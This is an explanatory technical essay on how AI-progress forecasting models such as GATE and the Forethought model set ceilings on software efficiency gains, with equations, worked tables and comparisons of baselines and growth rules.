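# Ceilings on software efficiency gains in forecasts of AI progress: how to set them and how much they matter

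## What software efficiency is and why models cap it

Forecasts of AI progress often treat the resources behind an AI system as the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform multiplied by software efficiency. Software efficiency is a multiplier for how much each operation achieves, and it rises as researchers find better algorithms and better data. Some models put an upper limit on this multiplier, called the software ceiling.

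Published ceilings vary widely. GATE, a model of AI and economic growth from the research organisation Epoch AI, lets users set the ceiling anywhere from 50 to 10^8 times the efficiency of software at the start of 2025 (Epoch AI, *GATE*, 2025). Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a range from 10^6 to 10^16 relative to a later baseline, the software of the first AI that can fully automate AI research. Anyone who builds or runs such a model has to choose a ceiling, so they need to know which value the evidence supports and whether a different one would change the forecast.

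### Computation, software and effective compute

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP a second, or roughly 3 × 10^22 in a year of running continuously. Because the quantities vary so widely, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so 4 OOMs are a factor of 10,000.

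An AI system uses computation in two phases, training and inference. During training, the computer adjusts the system's internal numbers, called weights, until the system performs well on a large body of data. During inference, the computer runs the system by applying the finished weights to new work. The developer needs to train the system only once, because it can copy the weights as often as it likes, but every use of a copy takes more computation. "Training compute" is the number of FLOP used in training.

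Forecasts of AI progress use "software" broadly. Davidson and Houlden include every source of AI progress except additional computing power: algorithms, data, fine-tuning (further training for particular uses), the programs that developers wrap around a model, and techniques that let a model reason for longer before it answers. In a 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, software improves when a developer can reach the same capability with less training compute.

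Software efficiency, S, measures that saving. It is the number of units of computation needed with baseline software to match what one unit of physical computation achieves with current software. The baseline is the date or AI system from which the modeller counts, and S equals 1 there. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by S.

Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP on a training run, and its software is ten times as efficient as the baseline. The run is equivalent to 10^27 FLOP with baseline software. The developer could have reached the same result with baseline software and ten times the physical compute, and the two routes are interchangeable in a model of this type.

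A software ceiling, S_max, limits only one of those routes. If S_max is 10^4, then 10^26 physical FLOP can never provide more than 10^30 effective FLOP, and any further gain has to come from more or better chips. How much this matters depends on how much effective compute is needed. Many models include a training requirement, T, which is the effective compute assumed necessary to train AI that can do all tasks. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has a median T of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Under a ceiling of 10^4 from the same baseline, a developer would need at least 10^32 physical FLOP to meet that requirement, the output of about three billion H100s running at full capacity for a year. Under a ceiling of 10^8, about 330,000 H100s would be enough.

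Software efficiency could reach its ceiling within a decade. The Epoch AI essay offers a guess that it has lately grown about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, software would reach a ceiling of 10^8 in eight years and a ceiling of 50 in about twenty months. If the guess is right, software passed the ceiling of 50, the lowest in GATE's range, during 2026. But the interval is too wide to rule that ceiling out, since a fiftyfold gain would take more than five years at twofold a year.

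Using a single multiplier also assumes that an improvement is worth the same factor in small and huge training runs, but some gains are scale-dependent, meaning their benefit grows with the amount of compute. The essay's example comes from the paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. For such gains, software efficiency has a definite value only at a specified scale, a problem Epoch lists among the limitations of GATE.

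### The feedback loop and the returns to research

AI research is cognitive work, so AI that is good enough can do it. Davidson and Houlden describe a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which produces better software, which in turn makes AI better. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can use the chips it already owns to run twice as many AI researchers or to train more capable ones. A software intelligence explosion occurs when this loop makes AI progress accelerate while computing hardware stays fixed.

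Whether the loop accelerates depends on how hard the next improvement is to find. This is measured by r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is the total to date, and 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people do. Epoch's analysis of computer vision, which Davidson and Houlden take as their starting point, gives an r of about 1.4, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research effort went with a 2.6-fold gain in training efficiency.

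r is lower because improvements get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones, and because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces the parameter to work on research productivity by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, where r is the ratio of a term for duplication to a term for the growing difficulty of finding improvements. After several upward and downward adjustments to the computer-vision figure, Davidson and Houlden settle on a range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. The value that matters most is 1, and the range includes values on both sides of it.

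### What happens without a ceiling

A stripped-down version of the loop shows why. Let E be cumulative research effort, and set both E and S to 1 at the moment when AI takes over the research. By the definition of r, S = E^r. Chips are fixed, so the research that AI does in a year is proportional to S. To keep the numbers simple, assume that AI at its starting level would need one year to match all the research that people had done before. Effort then grows at the rate

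dE/dt = S = E^r.

With r = 1, the solution is exponential growth. With r = 2, it is E = 1/(1 − t), where t is time in years, so S = 1/(1 − t)^2. At t = 1 the denominator is zero and software efficiency is infinite. For any r above 1, software efficiency becomes infinite after 1/(r − 1) years.

| r | First doubling of S | Second doubling | Third doubling | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | Growth keeps slowing but never stops |
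| 1 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 2.5 months | 1.8 months | Infinite after 12 months |

In the last row, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time if their lengths shrink by a constant factor, just as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1.

Davidson and Houlden's Forethought model adds to this sketch by allowing for duplicated effort and a fixed supply of compute for experiments. Both make the acceleration gentler, but efficiency still diverges. Their median inputs are that software efficiency had been doubling every three months, that full automation makes progress eight times faster, and that r is 1.2. The first doubling after automation then takes about eleven days, and each later one takes about 97% as long as the one before. If r stayed at 1.2 forever,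 software efficiency would become infinite after about eleven months. With r at 2.5, this would take just over three months.

No real software can do this. As Davidson and Houlden remark, a basic calculator will never match the cognitive performance of a top human expert, whatever program it runs. So they add a ceiling and make r fall as software approaches it. Epoch has a separate reason for the ceiling in GATE, which applies even without the divergence. For a fair number of standard algorithms, computer scientists have proved that no other method's running time grows more slowly with the size of the problem, and Epoch infers that AI software very probably has an upper bound too. On this view, a model with r below 1 should also have a ceiling, since its software efficiency still grows past every finite limit if the simulation runs for long enough.

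Even people who expect a great deal of progress agree that some limit exists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that the software feedback loop must eventually plateau, but places the upper bound very far above current levels because it estimates that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people do.

The threshold at r = 1 assumes that extra research labour can make up for a fixed supply of compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out what happens when it cannot do so well enough. Fixed compute then limits useful research effort however many AI researchers there are, and growth explodes only if each advance makes the next one so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could also have set off the explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits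 the threshold in two, so that the returns from more efficient AI and the returns from more capable AI must each be high enough. In that model, too, growth that keeps accelerating reaches infinity in finite time, so a modeller who allows sustained acceleration has to deal with the infinity.

Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that progress will initially accelerate after automation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats the evidence on returns as inconclusive. A forecaster who shares either view and samples r from a range will draw values above 1 in a good share of the runs. If the simulation has full automation and no ceiling, software efficiency heads towards infinity in each of those runs.

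### Three models

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model for his 2023 report, and Epoch wrote the code. The model estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. The median estimate is about three years. In the simulation, software, hardware and spending grow faster as AI takes over more of the work.

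GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) followed in March 2025. Ege Erdil started the project at Epoch AI. It models how investment in AI, the automation of work and the growth of output affect one another. An imaginary planner divides the economy's resources between consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximize the value of consumption over time. Epoch AI's documentation describes the results as forecasts conditional on the inputs, not as Epoch's own predictions.

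Davidson and Tom Houlden published the Forethought model, named after the research organisation that released it, in August 2025. It starts where the Full Takeoff Model's question ends, but for only one industry, since it assumes that AI research is already fully automated. It holds computing power constant to estimate how fast and how far software alone could go. They estimate about a 60% chance that the explosion will fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it will fit in more than ten. They consider the distance to the ceiling an especially uncertain input.

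### The steps in setting a ceiling

A modeller who wants to choose a ceiling and defend it can proceed in this order:

1. Write the ceiling into the growth equation, which means deciding how early and how sharply progress slows as S approaches S_max.
2. State the baseline. A ceiling of 10^6 from today's software and a ceiling of 10^6 from AI that automates research are different claims.
3. Estimate the room for improvement by comparing the compute that AI training takes with the computation a human brain performs while it learns.
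4. Look for mathematical lower bounds on the compute that a task requires, whatever the algorithm.
5. Extrapolate from the gains that software has already made.
6. Check that the number does not also stand in for limits that belong elsewhere in the model, such as scarce chips or slow experiments.
7. Run the model with low and high ceilings and see whether the answer to the question at hand changes.
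8. Weigh the estimates against each other and settle on a range.

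## Writing the ceiling into the growth equation

Besides the ceiling itself, a simulation needs a rule for how software grows toward it. Growth can continue at full speed until S reaches S_max and then stop, or it can slow from the start. Two modellers who both choose a ceiling of 10^4 can get forecasts many years apart if they choose different rules.

### GATE's equation

In GATE, spending on research drives software efficiency. With no ceiling, S would grow at the rate

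g_S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Here g_S is the yearly increase in S as a share of its current level. The *GATE* paper explains the other symbols and their default values as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| S | Software efficiency | 1 at the start of 2025 |
| I | Yearly spending on software research | $5 billion at the start |
| λ | How strongly extra spending speeds up growth | 0.14 |
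| φ | How quickly improvements get harder to find | 0.32 |
| θ | Scaling constant that makes growth start at the chosen rate | 0.0307 |

With these values, doubling the research budget raises the growth rate by only about 10%, and each doubling of S lowers it by about 20%. Software progress therefore slows unless spending keeps rising, even without a ceiling on efficiency.

Epoch adds the ceiling by multiplying this growth rate by a factor, Λ:

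(dS/dt)/S = g_S × Λ

Λ = (log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S(0))

S(0) is software efficiency at the start of the simulation. The denominator is the distance from the start to the ceiling in orders of magnitude (OOMs), and the numerator is the distance remaining, so Λ falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the ceiling. If S_max is 10^4, Λ is 0.75 after a tenfold gain, 0.5 after a hundredfold gain and 0.25 after a thousandfold gain. Each OOM of progress lowers the growth rate by a quarter of its original value. With a ceiling of 10^8, each OOM lowers it by an eighth.

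GATE applies the same factor to hardware efficiency, which has a ceiling five orders of magnitude above its starting level. Slower growth in software efficiency has a more immediate effect, because software improvements make every existing chip more productive, while hardware improvements only help with chips bought later.

### The default values in GATE

The *GATE* paper gives two different defaults for S_max, 10^4 in its parameter table and 10^5 in the heading of the explanation below it. Epoch AI's online documentation gives 10,000 in both places, and the paper's argument from past progress also points to four more orders of magnitude. So 10^4 is probably the intended default, and 10^5 is probably a slip or a leftover from an earlier draft.

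The table is not reliable enough to settle this without that support. It lists a default of 0.0625 for λ but a range of 0.14 to 1, so the default falls outside the range. The explanation and the documentation both give 0.14 as the default, so the table has probably swapped the default and the lower bound.

The paper also gives a different range for the ceiling (50 to 10^8) than the documentation does (100 to 10^12). Epoch bases both ranges on rough arguments about human learning, mathematical bounds and past gains, and calls the parameter highly speculative. Anyone who publishes a GATE result should state the value of S_max they used, because "the default" could refer to more than one value.

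The fitted equation also starts with a higher growth rate than the evidence Epoch AI cites for it supports. Epoch assumes that software efficiency doubles about every 16 months and converts this to 70% a year, which is about right for the total gain over a year (68%). But the equation takes a continuous rate, which is 0.52 for a 16-month doubling time. The paper calculates θ using 0.7, a rate at which software efficiency doubles every 12 months.

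### How GATE's ceiling changes the path

To see what the ceiling does by itself, hold the underlying growth rate at a constant g, so that nothing else slows software down. Let M be the natural logarithm of S_max. Since S starts at 1, ln S starts at 0, and GATE's equation becomes

d(ln S)/dt = g × (1 − ln S / M)

Now let y be the distance still to go, M − ln S. It shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size:

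dy/dt = −(g/M) × y

This is the equation for radioactive decay, and its solution is y = M × e^(−gt/M). Substituting back gives the path of software efficiency:

ln S = M × (1 − e^(−gt/M))

The distance to the ceiling has a half-life of (M/g) × ln 2. For a ceiling of 10^4 and a g of 0.7, that is 9.1 years. Software has four OOMs ahead of it at the start, two after 9.1 years and one after 18.2 years, by which time it has improved a thousandfold. To find the time needed for any other gain, solve the same equation for t:

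t = −(M/g) × ln(1 − ln S / M)

The table shows the results in years, with g at 0.7.

| Ceiling | Tenfold gain | Hundredfold gain | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 6.6 | 9.9 |
| 10^12 | 3.4 | 7.2 | 11.4 |
| 10^8 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 12.4 |
| 10^5 | 3.7 | 8.4 | 15.1 |
| 10^4 | 3.8 | 9.1 | 18.2 |

Every ceiling in the table delays a thousandfold gain, even though all of them are well above it. Even the ceiling of 10^12, which is a billion times higher than that gain, delays it by a year and a half. The paper's two defaults give arrival times for the gain that differ by about three years.

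The ceiling slows growth immediately. If it is set at 10^4, the growth rate falls from 0.70 to 0.65 after one year, to 0.48 after five and to 0.33 after ten. By then software is 135 times as efficient as at the start, compared with about 1,100 times without the ceiling.

If g is 0.52 instead, which matches a doubling every 16 months, all the times in the table grow by about 35%. A thousandfold gain then takes 13.3 years with no ceiling and 24.6 years with a ceiling of 10^4. That ceiling still makes the thousandfold gain take 85% longer, as it does at any constant g.

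In a full GATE run the underlying growth rate changes from year to year, but a version of the result still holds. Add up the underlying growth over time to get the gain that software would have made with Λ removed from the equation and the underlying growth left as it was. If that gain is u OOMs and the ceiling is m OOMs above the start, the actual gain is

m × (1 − e^(−u/m)) OOMs

With a ceiling of 10^4, three OOMs of underlying growth become 2.1 OOMs of actual growth, and six become 3.1. A burst of investment can speed up the approach to the ceiling, but each further OOM of underlying growth it produces adds less actual growth.

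Constant underlying growth is a simplification, because research spending has to rise to sustain it as software improvements become harder to find. With the paper's values of λ and φ, keeping g at 0.7 through a thousandfold gain would require about seven million times the initial budget, which is more than 300 times the output of the world economy. Epoch AI's documentation instead sets the ratio λ/φ to 1.25 and λ to 0.14, which would make φ about 0.11. The budget would then have to grow about 250-fold, to $1.3 trillion a year.

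Epoch divides a λ of 0.4 for human research labour by returns of 1.25 to get a φ of 0.32. It then lowers λ to 0.14, because more money does not buy proportionally more research, but in the paper it keeps φ at 0.32. Repeating the division with the lower λ gives a φ of 0.11. If spending stayed at $5 billion a year and software had no ceiling, a thousandfold gain would take about 36 years with a φ of 0.32 and about 15 years with a φ of 0.11. Modellers who set a ceiling should therefore settle φ too, since it can matter more than the ceiling.

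### A hard stop and other shapes

The simplest alternative to GATE's rule is a hard stop, where software grows at its underlying rate until it reaches S_max and then stops growing. Logistic growth, the standard S-curve of population biology, falls between the two. It multiplies the underlying rate by 1 − S/S_max, which uses S itself where GATE uses its logarithm, so growth slows much later. At a tenth of the ceiling, logistic growth still runs at 90% of the underlying rate, while growth under GATE's rule with a ceiling of 10^4 has fallen to 25% of it.

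The next table has the years needed for different gains when the ceiling is 10^4 and g is 0.7 under all three rules.

| Gain | GATE's rule | Logistic growth | Hard stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 100-fold | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 1,000-fold | 18.2 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 5,000-fold | 34.0 | 13.2 | 12.2 |

Logistic growth and a hard stop give almost the same forecast until software gets close to the limit. GATE's rule diverges from both early on, and under it software takes a long time to reach even half the ceiling.

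The rule can matter more than a difference of several OOMs in the ceiling. With a hard stop at 10^4, software reaches that level in 13.2 years and stays there. Under GATE's rule with a ceiling of 10^8, software takes 18.2 years to reach 10^4. So for the first 18 years, the ceiling that is 10,000 times lower is the more optimistic assumption. Comparing two models' ceilings without comparing their rules can therefore give the wrong answer about which model is more optimistic.

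GATE itself contains a limit that has little effect until the installed stock of compute approaches it. Waste heat restricts how much physical computation the world can do in a year, and the *GATE* paper represents this by setting usable compute to Q/(Q/C_L + 1), where Q is the installed stock and C_L is the limit. When the installed stock is a tenth of the limit, about 91% of that stock is usable.

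The right shape depends on how discoveries become rarer as software improves, which can't be inferred from a proof that software has an upper bound. GATE's rule fits a world in which researchers use up a fixed stock of improvements, so that each OOM leaves fewer for the next. If improvements instead stay about as easy to find until none are left, a hard stop fits better. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but GATE's rule may slow growth too much. The parameter φ already makes growth fall as software improves, and researchers estimate it from past data. If a distant ceiling was already slowing past software progress, the estimate of φ includes some of that slowdown, and multiplying by Λ counts it again.

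A modeller can test the shape of the slowdown separately from the height of the ceiling by raising Λ to a power k. Setting k to 1 gives GATE's rule, and setting it to 0 gives a hard stop. With k at 0.25 and a ceiling of 10^4, a thousandfold gain takes 11.3 years, compared with 9.9 under the hard stop and 18.2 under GATE's rule. Software also reaches the ceiling after 17.5 years, which never happens under GATE's rule.

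### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's earlier model also has an equation in which research drives software growth. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. The summary lists the model's main assumptions, including the training requirement, the growth of investment and the diminishing returns to research, but it gives no equation or default value for a software ceiling, so both remain unconfirmed. A modeller who needs them can look for them in Davidson's separate mathematical description or in the code that Epoch wrote. GATE borrows other parts of Davidson's approach, but that doesn't show that his model uses GATE's rule for the ceiling. Epoch AI credits him with an argument that leaves room for about 12 OOMs of software gains, but this doesn't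 establish that his model sets a ceiling at that level.

Adding the growth rates in such a model shows the effect of any ceiling. In Davidson's rough version without AI automation, effective compute in the largest training run grows by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. His best guess is that about four OOMs separate AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that can perform all of them, so crossing that gap takes eight years. He estimates that software has recently been doubling roughly once a year, or 0.3 OOMs. If software contributes 0.3 of the 0.5 OOMs, and it were already at its ceiling at the start of the gap, hardware and spending would supply only 0.2 OOMs a year and crossing the gap would take 20 years. The delay would be shorter if software reached its ceiling halfway across.

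### The Forethought model

Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling somewhere else. They leave the growth rate alone and lower r, the returns to software research. Their model starts from three equations:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (b × L)^α × (c × C)^(1−α)

L = d × S

R, the total research input, combines cognitive labour, L, with the compute available for experiments, C, which stays constant. L is proportional to S because AI does all the research. The exponent α (median 0.5) is the weight of labour in research, and λ (median 0.6) allows for duplicated effort when more researchers work in parallel. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and the constants a, b, c and d together set the initial speed.

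Substituting L and R into the top equation gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λα−β). When S doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λα−β), and the time needed for the next doubling changes by the inverse of that. Davidson and Houlden define p = λα and r = λα/β, which turns the rule into

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

At the median values, p is 0.3 and r is 1.2, so the exponent is −0.05 and each doubling time is 97% of the previous one.

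To add a ceiling, they count the doublings between the start and the limit. Call this number N and the starting value of r r_0. After every doubling they subtract r_0/N from r, so after i doublings

r = r_0 × (1 − i/N)

and r is zero when software arrives at the ceiling. The fraction in brackets is the share of the distance still ahead, the same quantity as Λ in GATE. GATE multiplies the growth rate by it, whereas the Forethought model multiplies the returns to research. If cumulative research effort grew at a steady rate, the two would come to much the same thing, because halving r would halve the pace of progress. But in the Forethought model research effort depends on software, so lowering r first weakens the acceleration and only later slows progress below its starting speed.

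Acceleration ends when r falls to 1. Setting r_0 × (1 − i/N) equal to 1 and solving for i/N gives

i/N = 1 − 1/r_0

The share of doublings during which progress accelerates does not depend on how far away the ceiling is. At the median r of 1.2, progress accelerates for one sixth of the doublings and slows down for the other five sixths. At 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, it accelerates for 72% of them. If r starts at or below 1, progress never accelerates.

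Davidson and Houlden express the distance to the ceiling as 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates, with 11 in the middle, and convert each year into four doublings. N, the number of doublings to the ceiling, therefore runs from 24 to 64, with 44 in the middle. A 10^11 gain in training efficiency is only about 37 doublings, but the simulation measures software by the number of parallel copies of an AI that would be equally useful. In a variant that starts before AI has fully automated research, they raise the range to 9 to 19 OOMs and the median r to 1.7.

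Running their rule with N at 44, p at 0.3 and a first doubling of eleven days gives the following results.

| r at the start | Doublings before acceleration ends | Peak speed compared with the start | Length of the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7 | 1.2 times | About 600,000 years |
| 2.5 | 26 | 9 times | 11 months |
| 3.6 | 32 | 31 times | 8 days |

At the median r, the ceiling stops acceleration very early, and progress peaks at about 16% above its initial speed. Halfway to the ceiling, software still doubles in only three weeks, but three quarters of the way there a doubling takes about a year, and in practice software never gets near the stated limit. At an r of 3.6, the same rule acts more like a hard stop, because software reaches the ceiling while still doubling faster than it did at the start.

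Raising the ceiling adds to total progress almost one for one in runs with a high r. When r is near 1, software would take centuries to cross most of the added distance, so the main benefit is that r declines more slowly early on.

Davidson and Houlden warn that their assumption of a steady decline in r could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen while software is still far from the limit, for instance because further progress needs experiments too large for the available compute. Or r might stay close to its current value until software is within one OOM of the ceiling. In the second case, with N at 44 and r staying at 1.2 until the last OOM, progress would peak at about four times its initial speed instead of 1.2 times. With r at 2.5, it would peak at about 160 times its initial speed instead of nine times.

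Another variant in the same paper shows that the time taken by the last doublings depends heavily on details of the rule. In this variant, AI developers spend part of each software gain on shortening training runs, so that training does not delay research as it speeds up. Davidson and Houlden represent this by replacing the exponent x = p(1/r − 1) with x/(1 + |x|). Since the new exponent is always below 1, no doubling can take more than twice as long as the one before it. At the median settings, the last doubling takes about 26 years, compared with about 600,000 years in the main version. The paper's headline probabilities hardly change, because they concern the fastest year or few months, and most of the difference arises long afterwards.

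The ceiling also affects the starting value of r, though less visibly. Before their last adjustment, Davidson and Houlden estimate r at 1.7. They then assume that software is about ten OOMs from its limit, so r falls by 0.17 with each OOM of improvement. They also assume that software will improve by about three OOMs by 2030, which lowers r by 0.5 to the median of 1.2. If the limit were only six OOMs away, the same calculation would give 0.85, and progress would slow from the start. With 16 OOMs, it would give about 1.4. Someone who enters a lower ceiling in the online version of the model but leaves r at 1.2 has therefore made only one of the two changes that Davidson and Houlden's reasoning requires.

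## Stating what the ceiling is measured from

GATE's default ceiling is 4 OOMs, and the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range is 11 OOMs. Measuring both from the same date would widen the gap. The two figures also cover different kinds of software gain, so the gap is not purely a disagreement.

A modeller has to settle four things before a ceiling has a definite meaning:

1. What is the baseline?
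2. Does the ceiling cover training AI, running it, or both?
3. Does it apply only to deep learning?
4. Does it mean more capability from the same compute, or the same capability from less compute?

### The baseline

A baseline can be a date or an AI system. *GATE* uses a date, the start of 2025. That suits a simulation that begins then, but anyone who restarts the model from a later year has to divide the ceiling by the software efficiency gained since 2025 began. If software efficiency doubles every 16 months, a ceiling of 10^4 from the start of 2025 is a ceiling of about 3,500 from the start of 2027. Restarting also resets GATE's slowdown factor, Λ, to 1, so the modeller has to enter the growth rate at the new start date. Keeping the old rate would undo the slowdown that had already happened.

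Davidson and Houlden measure the ceiling from the first AI system that can fully automate AI research. They define full automation as the ability to replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which multiplies research labour by 900. They mention that a weak definition might require only a tenfold increase and a strong one a 100,000-fold increase. Under a stronger definition, more software progress happens before the baseline AI exists, so less remains afterwards.

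This kind of baseline also needs an assumption about training compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that the AI takes 10^28 FLOP to train. Forethought's research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (March 2025) puts the ceiling at about 12 OOMs, with a range of 9 to 15, above a then-hypothetical "GPT-6" trained on 10^29 FLOP. It gets that compute figure by assuming that training compute will grow by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also assumes 10^29 FLOP, but for the first AI that matches top human experts. It gives a ceiling of about 12 OOMs in the main text and about 13 in the summary.

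The August paper's figure is 11 OOMs and the March figure is 12 because they assume different amounts of training compute. Both start by comparing the AI's training with human learning, so an AI that needs ten times as much compute to reach the same ability has one more OOM of inefficiency to remove. A modeller who used the figure of 12 for an AI of that ability trained on 10^27 FLOP would set the ceiling two OOMs too high.

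### Converting between baselines

Two baselines for the same limit differ by the software gain that separates them. In OOMs,

ceiling from the earlier baseline = ceiling from the later baseline + software gain in between.

Suppose AI first automates AI research at the start of 2030, and software efficiency improves by one OOM every two years until then. Davidson and Houlden take this rate from Epoch for improvements in pre-training, the main phase of training a language model. The five years from the start of 2025 add 2.5 OOMs, so a ceiling of 6 to 16 OOMs measured from the automated researcher becomes 8.5 to 18.5 OOMs measured from the start of 2025. The midpoint moves from 11 to 13.5.

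Both the date and the rate are guesses. If software efficiency doubled every 16 months, the same five years would add only 1.1 OOMs, while tenfold growth each year would add 5. If automation instead arrived in 2035 and software kept gaining an OOM every two years, the shift would also be 5 OOMs.

Davidson and Houlden make a similar adjustment in the variant that starts with the AI of 2025 and reaches full automation after five years. Its range of 9 to 19 OOMs is 3 OOMs higher than the main range. That difference is close to the 2.5 OOM adjustment in the example.

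The table applies the 2.5-OOM shift to every ceiling that starts from a future AI system. The date is less certain for the systems trained on 10^29 FLOP. But Davidson and Houlden cite an Epoch estimate that the biggest AI company could do a training run that large by the end of the decade, so 2030 is a reasonable guess for them too. All figures are in OOMs, with the default or middle value in brackets.

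| Source | Published ceiling | Baseline | Ceiling from the start of 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | 1.7 to 8 (4) | Start of 2025 | 1.7 to 8 (4) | Training and running, deep learning only |
| Forethought, March 2025 note | 9 to 15 (12) | Projected "GPT-6", 10^29 FLOP | 11.5 to 17.5 (14.5) | Training |
| Davidson and colleagues | About 12 or 13 | AI at the level of top experts, 10^29 FLOP | About 14.5 or 15.5 | Training |
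| Davidson and Houlden, main model | 6 to 16 (11) | First AI to automate AI research, 10^28 FLOP | 8.5 to 18.5 (13.5) | Training |
| Davidson and Houlden, gradual variant | 9 to 19 | AI of 2025 | About 9 to 19 | Training |

As published, the range in the *GATE* paper overlaps with Davidson and Houlden's main range. When both are measured from 2025, they no longer overlap, because GATE's range ends at 8 and theirs begins at 8.5. The wider range in Epoch's online documentation, which goes up to 12, still overlaps with Davidson and Houlden's.

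Conversely, using GATE's default ceiling in the Forethought model requires subtracting 2.5 OOMs, which leaves 1.5. GATE's lowest ceiling, a factor of 50, can't be used there because software would have passed it before 2030.

### Training, running or both

In GATE, a single S multiplies all the usable compute in the economy, and the planner divides the result between training and running AI. So the ceiling limits both how many AI workers the economy can run and how capable they can become.

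GATE's default inputs show the size of this effect. The economy starts with 10^28 FLOP a year for running AI, and replacing one human worker at the hardest tasks takes 10^24 effective FLOP a year. Once AI is capable of those tasks, the initial chips could run 10,000 such workers with 2025 software. At a software ceiling of 10^4 they could run 100 million, and at 10^8 a trillion. To match the human workforce, which GATE puts at 3.6 billion, the initial chips would need software 360,000 times as efficient as in 2025. With software at the default ceiling of 10^4, the economy would need 36 times its initial physical compute for running AI.

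The Forethought figures cover only training. According to the March note, other kinds of gain would probably raise its estimate somewhat. Entering the note's figure in GATE without adjustment would assume that the compute needed to run AI can fall by the same factor as the compute needed to train it, which need not be true. When Davidson and Houlden estimate the returns to research, they reckon that doubling training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model of given ability by a factor of √2. At that ratio, a 10^4 gain in training efficiency would cut the compute needed to run AI by a factor of only 100. GATE's initial chips would then support a million workers at the hardest tasks, not 100 million. Methods that directly reduce the compute needed to run AI could close some of that gap.

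The boundary between software and other inputs also differs. GATE lets an AI system make up for a smaller training run by computing for longer on a task. By default, the system can use up to 10^5 times as much running compute, and every two OOMs of that replace one OOM of training. This can add as much as 2.5 OOMs to the effective size of the largest training run, and none of it counts towards S. Davidson and Houlden include techniques for longer reasoning in their definition of software. If a modeller raised a training-only ceiling to include these techniques and then used it in GATE, the model would count their gains twice.

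### Deep learning or any software

The *GATE* paper describes its ceiling as the maximum efficiency within "the current paradigm of deep learning", meaning training large neural networks on data. Davidson and Houlden set no such restriction. Their list of possible gains includes learning algorithms vastly more complicated than the brain's and, at the extreme, AI systems that learn nothing because other AI systems have written their knowledge in directly.

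Lifting the restriction can raise the ceiling but never lower it, because the best deep-learning software would still be available. A ceiling of 4 OOMs for deep learning and one of 13.5 for all software could therefore both be right. They would still lead to very different forecasts, because GATE applies its ceiling for the whole simulation. A user who keeps the default assumes both that deep learning can improve by only 4 OOMs and that nothing more efficient will replace it.

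GATE's numbers also probably don't describe deep learning alone, because one of the arguments behind them uses the efficiency of the human brain, which is not a deep-learning system. A modeller who wants a limit for deep learning should give that argument less weight. Someone simulating several decades probably wants a limit for all software, and should then accept a higher number than the evidence on deep learning supports.

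Even an unrestricted software ceiling limits only efficiency gains, not what AI can do. Davidson and Houlden leave out the possibility that superhuman AI finds a radically different way to make progress. They think such a shift could bring massive progress without much increase in effective compute, and that it is more likely than a 30-OOM efficiency gain to produce 30 years of progress in one year.

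### More capability or less compute

Better software lets a developer train a more capable AI with the same compute, or an equally capable one with less. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the wider effects of these two uses the performance effect and the access effect. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model that reaches a given level of performance.

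A ceiling on software efficiency can limit either how far capability rises at fixed training compute or how far the compute needed for a fixed capability falls. Davidson and Houlden hold training compute fixed. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, an earlier forecasting tool, holds capability fixed, because it defines effective FLOP by the physical FLOP needed to reach a given level of performance.

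If an AI needs 10^28 FLOP to train, a software gain of 11 OOMs at fixed capability would let a developer train the same AI with 10^17 FLOP, which a single H100 performs in 100 seconds. With a gain of 16 OOMs, training would take a thousandth of a second. Davidson and Houlden think the limit on gains at fixed capability could be much smaller than their 6 to 16 OOMs, because at some point there is too little computation left to train the AI. Their example is that nobody could train human-level AI with the compute that GPT-4 uses for one pass through its network.

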